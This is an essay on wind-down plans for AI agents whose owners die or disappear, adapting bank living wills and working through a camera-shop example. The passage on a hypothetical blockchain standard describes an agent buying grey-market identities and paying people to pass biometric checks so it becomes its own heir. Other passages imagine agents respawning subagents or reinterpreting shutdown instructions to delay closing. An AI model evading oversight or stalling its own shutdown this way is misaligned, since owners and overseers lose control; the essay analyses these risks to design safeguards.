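Expiry dates help, but developers often let agents renew their own access because a task that runs for weeks can outlast its first access token. An expiry date does not limit an agent that can renew indefinitely. South suggests limiting the number of actions a credential allows. If the trader let her agent place 20 orders for parts before she had to renew its permission, and she died after the twelfth, it could place only eight more. This works even if nobody knows she is dead, but it does not refund the buyers.

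For companies, South envisions a formal process that an event such as a security alert can trigger. On consumer services, the user starts the process, for example by deleting the agent. A dead user cannot do this, so consumers, who are the most likely to run an agent alone, have the least protection if they die.

The way owners supervise agents may make an owner's absence harder to notice. An owner with dozens of agents cannot approve thousands of decisions a day, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. South therefore recommends setting limits in advance, such as a budget, and requiring approval only when an agent tries to do something unusual. This is a reasonable way to supervise a busy agent, but it means that an agent doing routine work may have no reason to contact its owner for months.

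### Earlier proposals for stopping agents

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in 2023, Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal, Miles Brundage and colleagues argued that people should always be able to interrupt an agent, and that an agent should have a fallback procedure for half-finished work. For instance, an agent stopped after inviting only some of the people to a meeting might need to tell the invitees that something has gone wrong. This is an early version of the distinction between an orderly wind-down and a plain halt. But the paper only offers suggestions, and these are of limited help if nobody is around to interrupt the agent. Hu and Fangting cite it as one of several proposals that depend on a human owner who keeps watching and can be found.

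Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, came closer to the problem of owner loss in a 2024 essay for *The Atlantic*. He was concerned about agents that people set running and then forget, and he called for standard ways for them to wind down, such as limits on how long they run or how much they do. His proposal isn't binding either, but it has an important advantage over a kill switch because nobody has to trigger the shutdown.

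A time limit also removes the need to prove that an owner is dead. If the camera agent needed renewing every 30 days, it could run for at most 30 days after the trader's death. But it would also stop if she went into hospital for six weeks and forgot to renew it. Financial firms face the same trade-off when they set the trigger for a wind-down.

### An imaginary inheritance law for agents

Hu and Fangting's imaginary standard for blockchain agents, ERC-42424, deals with owner loss more directly than any of these rules and proposals. It requires each agent to have a human owner and an heir. They developed it as a six-stage contest in which one side designs rules to keep agents under human control and the other looks for ways around them. They played both sides themselves, with help from AI language models, so the result is evidence of what could go wrong but not of how often it would.

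In the first stage, an owner sets up a self-funding agent, which belongs to whoever holds its private key, a long secret number. In the second stage, the owner dies or loses the key, without attackers having to do anything. The slow collapse of an online organisation whose members stop voting has the same effect.

In the third stage, the designers consider terminating the agent, setting it free, or letting someone inherit it. They choose inheritance because termination is impossible on this kind of blockchain and no one would answer for what a freed agent does. A registry records the owner's death, and the named heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a common pool that the community governs.

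The designers borrowed part of this from a real proposal, ERC-7878, which lets the owner of digital tokens record a will and name people to carry it out. After those people announce the death, the tokens pass to the heir at the end of a waiting period. Tokens can sit safely in a wallet during that time, but an agent goes on trading, so the heir may receive something quite different from what the owner left.

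The attackers return in the fourth stage with three ways to abuse the registry. They can bribe the people who certify deaths to certify that a living owner has died, and the system will then transfer that owner's agents to a thief. They can hide a real death and keep collecting the dead owner's profits. Or they can kill the owner to trigger the automatic transfer of valuable property. Ordinary inheritance creates the same incentive, but a court can refuse to let a murderer inherit, which would be harder if the property had already gone to an anonymous digital wallet.

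Forged death is the most relevant of these for an ordinary agent, because any plan that starts when an owner dies needs evidence of the death. How much a forger can gain depends on what that evidence triggers. If a false report only paused the camera agent until somebody checked, the trader would lose a few days' sales, but if it transferred the shop's bank balance to a supposed heir, she could lose all of that money.

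In the fifth stage, the designers tighten the rules. Several independent witnesses must confirm a death and put up money they can lose. The supposedly dead person gets time to object by proving they are alive, and every transfer is delayed. The designers also add biometric checks and government identity records to make it harder to register as a human. The fixes work in the story, but they make a fake human identity more valuable and bring back the registrars, notaries and courts that the blockchain was meant to make unnecessary.

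An agent takes advantage of this in the sixth stage. It buys identity credentials on the grey market and pays people to take the biometric checks. It uses these to create a fictitious person, whom it names as its heir. When the real owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself, with its paperwork in order. Hu and Fangting based this on a 2026 paper by Joshua Krook about an AI system that plans a crime and hires people who do not realise what they are helping with.

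The sixth stage depends on an agent that tries to avoid human control and can deceive identity checks. The same problem could arise without such an agent if a careless owner named an heir who has died or a company that no longer exists, because the form would look just as complete.

A named heir may also refuse the agent, and Hu and Fangting leave open what happens to an agent that nobody wants. The trader's brother might reasonably refuse to take over a camera shop with unpaid suppliers. Transferring ownership would be the wrong plan anyway, because the agent needs to close the shop and ERC-42424 is designed to keep agents going.

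Agents on an open blockchain do not have to follow the imaginary standard, and this is its weakest point. Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents to feral animals and suggest controlling them from outside, as a government might contain an invasive species it cannot wipe out. Websites could stop listing an agent's services, for example, and companies that issue digital currencies could freeze its money. These companies already exist, and they would not need to find the owner or prove that anyone had died.

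## What a wind-down plan for an AI agent would contain

No regulator has published a template for winding down an AI agent whose owner is gone. The plan described here adapts each part of a financial firm's wind-down plan to an AI agent, using invented probabilities and sums of money.

A wind-down plan for an AI agent would have seven parts: a trigger, an executor, an inventory, an order of steps, a reserve, a final state and a rehearsal. The trigger differs most from its equivalent in finance, because it depends on whether the owner is still present rather than on how much cash a firm has.

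### The trigger

An agent whose owner has died may have plenty of money and be working perfectly, so its wind-down plan cannot rely on a cash threshold as the trigger, as a payment firm's can. The trigger also has to start the wind-down without waiting for a board's decision.

The simplest trigger is a missed check-in. The owner confirms at regular intervals that she is still there, and the plan starts after a set number of days of silence. Engineers already monitor software this way. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent send a regular signal, or heartbeat, to a server, which marks the agent as unreachable when the heartbeats stop. The protocol relies on missing heartbeats because a crashed agent can't report its own crash, just as a dead owner can't report her death. But it would not detect an owner's death, because an agent like the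 camera trader's would keep sending heartbeats on time.

Rules that close idle accounts have the same gap. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must automatically disable accounts after a 35-day period* (2025) reproduces a security rule that exists because the owner of an idle account may not notice an intruder using it. Microsoft is previewing a similar feature for agents, which warns an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity and disables the agent's identity after 90, according to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to the company's documentation. But an agent that sells cameras every day is never inactive. Another preview feature is closer to a check-in because it requires someone to reconfirm an agent periodically.

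The easier it is for the trader to check in, the fewer false alarms there will be. South describes a standard method for an agent to send a request to its user's phone and keep working while it waits for an answer. A check-in service could use the same method to ask the trader to tap a button once a week.

The plan should also define what counts as losing the owner. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) addresses this for an imaginary standard with the opposite purpose, under which an agent starts work when its owner dies. Owners choose in advance which kinds of death count, including legal death and the loss of their digital keys, and who can attest to them. Silence is one kind of evidence, and longer silence counts for more. Stronger total evidence shortens the time for objections, and any authenticated sign of life from the owner cancels the process.

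It makes sense to cancel a wind-down at any sign of life too, since a living owner can always close the agent later. Using silence as the trigger also covers an owner in a coma, who has no death certificate. It does not cover an owner with dementia who still taps the button, so the plan might add a second trigger, such as a court appointing someone to manage her affairs. A company's dissolution usually leaves a public record, so its agents' plans can rely on that and use silence only as a backup.

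### How long to wait

For a waiting period of T days, the expected yearly cost is roughly

f(T)·C + q·h·T

Here f(T) is the average number of innocent absences longer than T days that the owner has in a year, C is the harm done by a false wind-down, q is the yearly chance that the agent loses its owner, and h is the harm the agent does each day it runs without one. As T grows, false wind-downs become rarer, but a real loss goes unnoticed for longer.

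Suppose a false wind-down would cost the trader $2,000 in lost sales and the work of reopening. She has a 2% chance each year of dying or otherwise disappearing, after which her agent would do $50 of harm a day. She is out of touch for more than a week once every two years, for more than 30 days once every 20 years, and for more than 90 days once every 200 years.

| Waiting period | False wind-downs, per year | Harm after owner loss, per year | Total |
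|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $1,000 | $7 | $1,007 |
| 30 days | $100 | $30 | $130 |
| 90 days | $10 | $90 | $100 |

Seven days is clearly too short, but the choice between 30 and 90 is close. Ninety days is cheaper only if the daily harm is below $75. If the yearly chance of owner loss were 10%, as it might be for a start-up, 30 days would cost $250 and 90 days would cost $460.

The least reliable number is f(90), because nobody has 200 years of records to check it against. If the trader were out of touch for 90 days once in 50 years, the two periods would cost the same. Gould complained that banks' bankruptcy triggers depended heavily on assumptions, and this formula has the same weakness. The formula also assumes that every day does equal harm, and it slightly overstates the total because the owner may have lived for some days after her last check-in.

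### Pausing before closing

Much of this cost comes from having only an all-or-nothing shutdown. An agent's plan can have stages instead, like the FCA's amber and red warning levels for firms. After 14 days of silence, the camera agent could pause new commitments, taking no orders and buying no parts or advertising, but still answer customers.

Suppose the trader is out of touch for more than 14 days once every five years, so f(14) is 0.2, and each false pause costs her $50. The pause cuts the daily harm from $50 to $5, and the full wind-down still starts at day 90. False pauses then cost $10 a year, and false wind-downs cost another $10. If she is gone, the harm is $50 a day for 14 days and $5 a day for 76 days, or $1,080. A 2% annual chance of that adds an expected $21.60 a year. The total is about $42 a year, compared with $100 without the pause.

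The date of the wind-down also matters much less if the agent pauses first. If the trader set the wind-down to start after 180 days of silence, and was out of touch for that long only once in 1,000 years, the yearly cost would be about $43 with the pause and $182 without it. The agent can wait longer before taking steps that nobody can undo, provided it quickly takes the ones she can reverse with a tap. Someone who forges proof of her death also gains little from a pause, because it moves no money.

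Some agents should keep certain tasks running. If an agent orders medicines for its owner's disabled father, stopping the orders could do more harm than letting them continue. Its plan has to name the purchases that will continue, much as a bank identifies the critical operations that must continue if it fails.

### The executor

The FCA's *WDPG 3 The concept and process of wind-down planning* (2016) recommends that a senior manager, or a small group of them, run a closure and answer to the board. A sole trader has no managers, and her executor comes to the business as an outsider. The executor is therefore more like the insolvency practitioner who takes over a failed payment firm than a senior manager.

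The trader might choose her bookkeeper, and name her brother as the person who can confirm her death. She also needs a deputy in case the bookkeeper is ill or has retired. Microsoft lets a company name a group as an agent's sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's powers. A group avoids dependence on one person, but each member may assume that another is dealing with the problem.

The executor has to know they have the job. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that a departing sponsor's agents transfer silently unless the company sets up automatic notices. Someone can then become responsible for an agent they have never heard of. The trader's plan should therefore include the bookkeeper's written acceptance, renewed perhaps once a year.

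The executor should get more powers as the evidence that the owner is gone gets stronger. Entradiff reports that in Microsoft's system, a sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can switch it back on. Similarly, the bookkeeper could be allowed to stop more of the agent's work during the pause, but not to restart sales or spend the reserve until somebody had confirmed the death or the full 90 days had passed.

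In many countries, authority to act for someone ends when they die, so a private note naming the bookkeeper may have no legal force after the trader's death. The trader would have to confirm the appointment in her will, or put the reserve in a trust with instructions for using it.

A simple script can stop orders and cancel access keys, but it can't telephone the brother and judge whether he seems to know what he is talking about. Shavit and colleagues point out that closing an agent gracefully may itself take an agent, perhaps a separate one. That seems safer, since the camera agent is instructed to sell cameras and may be what has gone wrong. They also suggest that the companies supplying the agent and its computing should be able to stop it in an emergency. For the trader, that would be a last resort if neither the bookkeeper nor the deputy answers, because the provider could halt the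 agent but would not know whom to refund.

### The inventory

A payment firm's resolution pack and a bank's virtual data room are both meant to help a stranger find things quickly. The FCA also praises firms that map each computer system they depend on, recording which company owns it, who could run it and whose servers it uses. An agent's inventory needs the same detail about five kinds of item, including any subagents (agents the main agent has started to do part of its work).

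| What to list | In the camera shop | What the plan would specify |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Website, email, payments, computing | The order in which to close them |
| Credentials | Access keys, a card saved with the parts supplier | Where they are, without copying them into the plan |
| Subagents | An agent that buys parts from its own budget | Who can stop it, and how |
| Open commitments | Unposted orders, parts on their way, advertising booked to the end of the month, guarantees on cameras already sold | Refund, return, cancel or pass to the estate |
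| Systems that depend on the agent | A friend's repair shop that takes bookings through the agent's calendar | Two weeks' notice to the friend |

The trader could easily forget the repair shop because she gets nothing from it. Regulators make banks look for such services because the people who would suffer from losing them are also outside the business.

A payment firm has five business days to correct its pack, which is reasonable if it changes banks every few years. But an agent can open an account or start a subagent in seconds, so a list written in the morning may be wrong by the evening. Software should therefore compile the inventory from current records. The server that Gosmar and colleagues propose would supply some of it, because agents register there and the server keeps a dated history of their status without storing their conversations. However, their protocol is a first draft,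 and such a server lists only the agents that report to it.

The inventory should include idle agents, which Microsoft warns can keep their access long after anyone has a use for them. An owner can also make the list easier to maintain by limiting how many agents need to be on it. Shavit and colleagues want the original user to be able to stop every subagent, which is hard when permissions pass down a long chain. The trader could avoid most of this problem by forbidding subagents to start their own.

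### The order of steps

The agent's plan can set out its steps in the same format as a financial firm's. But the order also depends on technical details that are easy to overlook, because each tool has to keep working until the last step that uses it. If the payment company sends its security codes by email, the email account has to stay open until the payment account is closed. If the email address uses the shop's own domain, the bookkeeper has to keep paying for the domain until then too.

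The executor should shut down subagents before the main agent, so that the main agent can still report what it asked them to do. But the executor must first remove the main agent's ability to start new subagents. Otherwise the main agent might replace the ones the executor shut down, for example by creating another subagent to buy parts.

Speed is the main difference from finance. A firm takes months to close, which gives people time to notice mistakes. An agent could refund every customer and close every account within a minute, so if it were working from the wrong list, the bookkeeper couldn't catch the mistake in time. The plan should therefore slow down irreversible steps. For example, the bookkeeper would approve the full list of refunds before the agent issued them, and the agent would wait a few days after the closing notice before deleting anything.

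Some of the work can happen long before the trigger. Shavit and colleagues ask whether users should approve an agent's action only if it comes with a fallback procedure. In a camera shop, this would take little work. Each time the agent took a payment, it could save the buyer's address, the amount and a refund instruction ready to send. The bookkeeper could then refund everyone even if the agent had crashed.

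### The reserve

The reserve has to cover the whole closure, as it does at a payment firm. But the camera shop has no staff to pay, and most of its reserve is for refunds.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing, 120 days at $3 a day | $360 |
| Notices to customers and storage of records | $90 |
| Refunds, 12 orders at $200 | $2,400 |
| Executor's fee | $1,000 |
| Margin of 20% | $770 |
| **Total** | **$4,620** |

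The agent needs enough computing for 90 days of silence from the trader and 30 days of closing. The refund figure assumes a rule limiting the agent to 12 unposted orders at a time. The shop reached 11 within four days of the trader's death, so without the limit it might have had 40 by the time the agent paused on day 14, and refunds would have cost $8,000.

The estimate also assumes that none of the buyers' own money is available. This is pessimistic, but a bank may freeze the trader's accounts when it hears that she has died, so the reserve should not sit in her ordinary account. The agent should not have access to it either, because it might spend the money on advertising. The bookkeeper or a lawyer should hold the money, and any prepaid computing should have an end date, or the reserve could keep the agent running long after it was supposed to stop.

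For a small shop, $4,620 is a lot to set aside. If the trader could otherwise earn 5% on it, the reserve costs her $231 a year, more than five times the $42 that the formula gives for the staged trigger. The cheapest way to reduce the reserve is to borrow from safeguarding and have the payment company hold each buyer's money until the parcel is in the post. Refunds would then come from the held money, and the reserve would fall to $1,740, which would cost her $87 a year.

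### The final state

Before the FCA cancels a closing firm's licence, it checks, among other things, for long-term commitments for which nobody has made acceptable arrangements. Nobody makes such checks when an agent stops, so the plan has to define when the work is finished, and the executor has to check that it is, for instance by trying the old access keys to make sure they fail.

The agent can be deleted, archived or transferred to someone else. For the camera shop, it makes sense for the bookkeeper to deprovision the agent and archive the sales records, because buyers may still claim on their guarantees and the tax authority may have questions. The archive should contain no working keys and no link to prepaid computing, so that paying an old bill cannot start the agent again.

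A delay before deletion helps if the inventory might be incomplete. Under the policy Microsoft is previewing, the system deletes an inactive agent's identity after 455 days, a year after disabling it. During that year the agent can do nothing, but if somebody discovers that payroll depended on it, an administrator can still restore it.

Handing an agent over to a new owner resembles selling a firm's business or transferring its customers to a competitor. The new owner should accept in writing, issue new keys and set up a new check-in. The plan should treat 30 days without a reply from the person named to take over as a refusal, because an agent whose new owner ignores it still has nobody overseeing it.

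An AI agent on an open blockchain may be impossible to delete. Hu and Fangting recall that stopping one rogue program, The DAO, took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network in 2016. Before launch, the owner has to settle how the agent will end, for example by writing an expiry date into its program, because an executor may be unable to add one later.

### The rehearsal

According to the FCA, testing is the best way for a firm to show that its wind-down plan would work. An agent's plan is easier to test than a firm's, because the owner can copy the agent, give the copy a simulated shop and customers, and move the clock forward by 90 days.

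Hu and Long have built a website where people rehearse something similar. Visitors draft instructions for an agent that would act after their death, then watch a simulation of it dealing with a grieving relative, an impostor or an unexpected request. This lets them find bad instructions and rewrite them while they still can. The site never activates these agents, and the project studies what people want to leave behind, so it provides no evidence that rehearsed plans work better.

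A copy cannot show whether the brother answers his phone or how long the bank takes to accept a death certificate, so the trader should also ask the bookkeeper to find the inventory and cancel one real key without help. The rehearsal should also include some problems, such as a buyer who has changed bank accounts and cannot receive a refund.

The plan should be reviewed and rehearsed again whenever the underlying AI model is replaced, even if the shop looks the same to customers. The new model may respond differently to an instruction such as "stop taking on commitments".

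### The camera shop, day by day

On Tuesday, day 0, the trader taps her weekly check-in in the morning and dies that afternoon. By Friday, 11 customers have paid for cameras. On Saturday, day 4, a twelfth order arrives and the agent marks everything as sold out because it has reached its limit, but it still orders parts and buys advertising.

The next check-in is due on day 7, and the service sends a request to her phone. Three days later it also emails her. The pause begins on day 14. The agent stops buying parts and advertising, and loses its permission to start subagents. It tells the 12 buyers that it does not know when their cameras will arrive, and offers them refunds. Five accept, and the agent returns their $1,000 from the shop's payment account.

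The service also alerts the bookkeeper, who phones the trader on day 15 and then her brother. He explains that she has died. On day 16 he informs her bank, which freezes the payment account, and on day 20 he sends the bookkeeper a copy of the death certificate. The service sends a final message to every address the trader registered and waits three days for a sign of life.

The wind-down starts on day 23. If the brother had been unreachable, it would have started on day 90. The bookkeeper checks the list of refunds and pays the remaining seven buyers $1,400 from the reserve. A closing notice goes up on the website, and the friend with the repair shop gets two weeks to find another calendar. The parts supplier agrees to take back an unopened delivery. The bookkeeper passes the supplier's unpaid invoice for an earlier delivery to the brother, because the reserve does not cover the shop's ordinary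 debts.

On day 37 the friend's notice runs out. The bookkeeper deprovisions the parts buyer, downloads the sales records and cancels the subscriptions. Two days later the main agent's identity is removed too. The bookkeeper tries the old keys, finds that none works, and closes the email account on day 40.

The closure has cost $2,610: $120 for computing, $90 for notices and storage, $1,400 for refunds and the $1,000 fee. The remaining $2,010 goes to the estate. The process has been slow, and some buyers have waited more than three weeks for their money, but nobody has had to guess the password to the dead owner's laptop.

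### When the agent looks like its owner

Suppose the trader gave the agent her own username and password to save a few minutes during setup. She also told the check-in service to count any login to the shop as a sign that she was alive, so that she could skip the weekly tap.

Because the agent logs in every few minutes, the service keeps recording the trader as present after she dies, and the agent does not pause on day 14. The limit of 12 orders still stops sales, but the agent keeps buying parts and advertising until the payment account is empty or the computing runs out. Nobody has told the bookkeeper, who still holds the full reserve, that the trader is dead.

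Even if the brother found the bookkeeper's number and sent the death certificate, the plan would not start. To protect a living owner, the plan lets any authenticated sign of life cancel the wind-down, and the agent would supply one within minutes even though its owner was dead.

The underlying weakness, according to South, is that systems often log what an agent does for a user as if the user had done it. A credential that names both the person and the agent fixes this by letting the service ignore the agent's logins. A rehearsal on a copy might well miss the mistake, because the copy would probably have its own test account. The trader would have found it by staying away from the shop for two weeks and seeing whether anything paused.

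## Does the reasoning behind bank plans carry over to agents?

The camera trader can write a workable plan for her agent, but that does not settle whether anyone should make her write one. The argument from bank plans to a duty for agents depends on four premises:

1. An agent that ends without a plan does more harm to outsiders than one that ends with a plan.
2. Owners will plan too little unless somebody makes them.
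3. Instructions written in advance will still suit the day when someone needs them.
4. Somebody will carry the plan out.

The failures of 2023 gave some reason to doubt the last of these even for banks. For agents, the answers depend a good deal on what they do and whom they deal with.

### Does an unplanned end do more harm?

Suppose a student has an agent that reads new biology papers every night and emails her a summary in the morning. She dies, and the agent stops three weeks later when her prepaid computing runs out. A plain halt is enough because nobody else used the summaries, and the agent held no money and had promised nothing to anyone. Making her write a seven-part plan would have wasted her time. At most, she should have given its email access an expiry date so that a thief could not use it later.

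An agent with open trades can do damage by stopping. Suppose it has borrowed 1,000 shares and sold them for $20 each, hoping to buy them back for less. It is set to buy them back if the price reaches $22, which would normally limit the loss to about $2,000. Then the owner dies, the agent's computing runs out, and the price climbs to $35. If nobody has bought the shares back by then, the loss is $15,000.

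Most of this harm falls on the owner's heirs, though. The broker who lent the shares might hold $10,000 of the owner's money as security, and would normally buy the shares back itself before losses used that up. The broker is at risk only if the price jumps too fast for that, say from $21 to $35 overnight, which would leave the account $5,000 short. A plan for this agent could be as short as a standing order with the broker to buy at $22. The plan should also specify when not to stop the agent, because halting it between two trades meant to offset each other would leave the estate with a risk nobody chose to take.

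The case for planning is much stronger when other people rely on the agent without thinking about it. Suppose a one-person company runs an agent that texts a clinic's patients the day before their appointments, and the messages stop when the owner dies. The patients don't notice, because someone who has forgotten an appointment isn't expecting a text about it. If the clinic has 200 appointments a week, an extra 5% of patients miss theirs without a reminder, and the clinic takes four weeks to work out what has gone wrong, 40 more people will have missed appointments, some of whom needed treatment. With two weeks' notice and a copy of the message schedule, a receptionist could have taken over.

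The clinic could have protected itself by asking for a plan when it hired the company, or by checking every day that the messages had gone out. A large hospital would probably do both. But the patients miss their treatment, and they had no say in the contract. They are much like people who depend on a bank's critical operations without being its customers.

The bank comparison doesn't fit an agent with its own funded wallet, because without a plan the agent may never shut down. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an agent "untethered" when there is no useful way to trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can hold responsible. An agent can become untethered when its owner dies or disappears. Some people also release agents on purpose, and some agents belong to shell companies with no money to pay claims. A chain of subagents can also grow so long that nobody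 can connect the last one to whoever started the first.

Such an agent can cause harm without being malicious. Pearson imagines a well-meaning one that accidentally drains someone's bank account for a good cause, and the victim would have no owner to complain to. If the agent does useful work for years and its customers would miss it, a plan could pass it to a new owner instead of closing it. But the longer an agent can run alone, the more chances it has to make a mistake that nobody corrects, so it needs a plan more than the agent with open trades does.

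The premise therefore holds for some agents and not for others. The danger signs are that an agent holds other people's money, has unfinished commitments, does work that others rely on, or can keep running when no one pays for it. A duty that covered every agent would also apply to a great many like the student's.

### Will owners plan without a duty?

Regulators think that large banks and payment firms will both plan too little, but for different reasons. With large banks, the reason is the prospect of a government rescue. Lenders who expect the government to repay them have little need to watch what a bank does with their money, and the bank has little reason to make itself easy to close. The Minneapolis Fed's *Forcing Financial Institution Change Through Credible Recovery/Resolution Plans* argued that the largest institutions had organised themselves in ways that led to bailouts, and had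 no incentive to write credible plans for avoiding them.

A government could try to fix this by promising never to rescue a bank. The Richmond Fed, a regional Federal Reserve bank, says this promise is hard to make because nobody knows how much a large failure would cost the economy. If officials thought a failure might cause a depression, they would be tempted to break the promise, and lenders know this. In a 2015 brief, the Richmond Fed described a living will as the roadmap that policymakers need before they can commit to the promise. Lenders who believed it would have more reason to monitor the bank.

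Almost none of this reasoning applies to agents. No government will rescue a camera shop, and nobody lends to one in the hope of a rescue. The reasoning might fit a company whose agents ran the payroll for half the employers in a country, because the government would probably feel it had to keep those agents running. Few such companies exist, and a rule written for them would be a poor guide for a sole trader.

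Payment firms don't usually get rescued either. Their customers bear the loss, and once the firm has failed there may be nothing left to sue for. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Pearson recounts that Steven Shavell formalised it decades ago. In his account, the threat of a lawsuit deters someone only up to the value of the assets a court could seize. A person with $10,000 can lose no more to a $10 million claim than to a $10,000 one.

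The same reasoning applies to an agent's owner. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of losing its owner, and that its customers would lose $60,000 without a plan but $4,000 with one. The plan costs $500 a year and prevents an average of $2,800 a year in losses, so it is well worth having. But the owner's side saves only the part of those losses that it would have had to pay.

| What the customers could claim against | Paid to customers without a plan | Paid to customers with a plan | Average yearly saving for the owner's side |
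|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $4,000 | $2,800 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $300 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An owner with $10,000 would spend $500 to save $300. A company that has paid out its money and dissolved has nothing left to lose, so it gains nothing by planning. The camera trader is somewhere in between, because customers can usually claim against a dead person's estate, but her brother would bear that cost after her death.

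So the payment-firm rationale fits agents well, except when the owner is rich enough to pay for all the harm and cares about whoever would have to pay once the owner is gone. It also suggests that the owners to worry about are small companies with few assets and many customers. They have the least reason to plan, although they may be more likely than large companies to disappear.

One objection is that people prepare for their own deaths without any legal duty. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) observe in *Enough*, a review of the evidence on medical living wills, that most Americans who need a will for their property have one, but only about 18% had a living will. In one study, all the dialysis patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had written one. Some people put it off, others doubted that the document would change anything, and many preferred to leave the decision to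 their families. In two large studies of patients, more than 70% wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation.

Requiring a wind-down plan is easier to justify for some agents than requiring a living will would be for patients. A patient can reasonably leave decisions to a family willing to make them, but the owner of an appointment-reminder agent without a plan would be leaving the problem to a clinic and its patients, who never agreed to take it on.

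The experience with medical living wills also suggests that weak legal duties achieve little. Since 1990, American law has required hospitals and other medical institutions to tell patients about living wills and similar documents. Fagerlin and Schneider report that this generally failed to produce a significant increase in their use, although it cost hospitals an estimated $102 million in start-up costs alone. The institutions handed out the information and did little more. A law that only required AI companies to show their customers a page about planning ahead would probably achieve about as little.

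The law also can't count on the agent to make up for an owner who didn't plan. A human shop assistant whose employer had died would wonder who would pay her wages, and might worry about taking money for cameras that nobody would ship. An AI agent may have no such worries. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement that help control human agents will work on AI agents that act extremely fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

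Pearson considers making an ownerless agent hold money that a court could seize, much as banks must hold capital, so that the agent has something to lose. The agent would need a lasting identity, a reason to value money, and assets within a court's reach. Pearson offers the idea as a thought experiment, not a recommendation, and agents cannot legally own assets today. For now, any incentive to plan has to apply to the owner, before the owner is gone.

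### Will old instructions suit the day?

People have long written medical instructions for a time when they cannot speak for themselves, and the results are discouraging. According to Fagerlin and Schneider, a policy of living wills can succeed only if people write them, know what they will want, and say it clearly. The document must then reach the person making the decisions, who must understand and follow it. They conclude that none of these conditions is met or is likely to be.

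People's wishes are unstable. An analysis of eleven studies found that only 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same over periods as short as two years. Wishes also depend on wording. Among 201 elderly people, 12% chose a treatment when researchers described it negatively, compared with 30% when they described it positively. More than three-quarters changed their minds at least once as the description changed. People also don't always know what they have signed. When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, they usually answered, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

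Once written, a patient's living will has to be found when it is needed. In a study of 182 patients who had written one before they were admitted to hospital, only 26% of their charts recorded it accurately, and 16% contained a copy. Whoever reads the living will also has to understand it. Close relatives guess a patient's wishes correctly about 70% of the time, and in the one randomised trial that Fagerlin and Schneider found, relatives who could consult the living will did no better than those who could not.

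The US President's Council on Bioethics also called it misleading to think that people could direct their own care simply by leaving detailed instructions. Baron (2020), a law professor at Temple University, points out that medical directives and wills for property are both attempts to bind the future, and that studies of end-of-life care have found serious problems with the process.

Much of this evidence is less damaging to an agent's plan than it seems. A medical living will is meant to record what the patient wants, which changes, while most of the camera trader's plan covers what she owes other people. A buyer who has paid for a camera wants the camera or the money, whatever the trader thought about refunds two years ago.

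Fagerlin and Schneider think property wills work better than living wills. Most people have little property and few plausible heirs, so there is less to decide. Lawyers have spent centuries developing standard wording with predictable meaning, and if a will is still unclear, the courts apply default rules. Closing a camera shop is more like dividing property than choosing medical treatment. A standard plan could refund customers, cancel subscriptions and close accounts unless the owner had written something else. It would be harder to write a plan for an agent that carries out a scientist's open-ended research, because only the scientist may know which half-finished experiments are worth saving.

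A smaller medical finding is that emergency doctors who had never met the patient predicted the patient's wishes better if they had the living will. Relatives already know the patient well, so the living will may add little for them. The trader's bookkeeper knows the accounts but not the agent, and an outsider who takes over a failed company may know neither, so a written plan should help them more than the living will helped the relatives.

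Finding the document is a more serious problem for agents. The trader's check-in service would alert her bookkeeper, but many owners would probably save a file on their own laptop and tell nobody.

### Binding the future

People sometimes write instructions in advance to keep anyone from changing them later, which is called pre-commitment. Feibelman (2011) connected this idea with banks in *Living Wills and Pre-Commitment*. Zhang lists him among the early optimists because he thought living wills could be one of the major innovations of the reforms after the financial crisis.

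A bank's plan can be seen as a promise to let investors take their losses, which is easy to make before a crisis but hard to keep during one. Money and Banking's *Living Wills or Phoenix Plans* (2014) favoured a plan based on fixed rules, which would restructure a failed bank so that it could keep operating. Fixed rules would give regulators less discretion, making it harder for them to break the promise that creditors would bear the losses.

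In practice, a bank's living will binds hardly anyone, since nobody has to follow it in bankruptcy. American Banker's *Why the Living Will Process Sets Banks Up for Failure* points out that creditors do not approve the plan or even see it, although an ordinary prearranged bankruptcy requires their agreement. In 2023, officials in the United States and Europe used their freedom to depart from such plans.

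An agent's plan can be much harder to ignore than a bank's, because software can carry it out before anybody has time to reconsider. Customers could then trust that a missed check-in would stop new orders. But a bad instruction would be equally hard to stop, and the trader might regret having such a binding plan after a false alarm.

### Can the agent interpret its own plan?

One possible reply to the medical critics is that an AI agent, unlike the documents they criticized, can think. Suppose the trader's plan calls for refunding every order that has not been posted. One buyer writes that she needs her camera for a wedding on Saturday and can collect it herself. A simple script would refund her. A capable agent might see that the instruction was meant to avoid keeping buyers' money without supplying the goods, and ask the brother whether he could hand over the camera.

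This would improve on a fixed list and let the owner write a shorter plan. But doctors and relatives can also think, and how they interpreted living wills was part of the problem. Fagerlin and Schneider describe research by Joan Teno and colleagues on why living wills so rarely changed a patient's care. Doctors kept finding that the patient was not yet "absolutely, hopelessly ill", so it never seemed to be time to use the document, though they were not deliberately ignoring it. By the time they agreed it was, further treatment looked pointless anyway.

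People who interpret instructions also tend to read them in light of their own preferences. In one study, all the doctors were willing to withhold resuscitation in line with a patient's directive, but only 13% were willing to withhold pain medication. An agent whose job is to sell cameras might likewise keep finding reasons to wait another week if its plan was to close "when the owner is clearly not coming back".

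The best compromise is to let the agent interpret how to close the business, but not whether to start closing it. Fourteen days of silence is a crude test, but nobody can reinterpret it to avoid closing. As with refunds, a person should approve any interpretation that would be hard to reverse.

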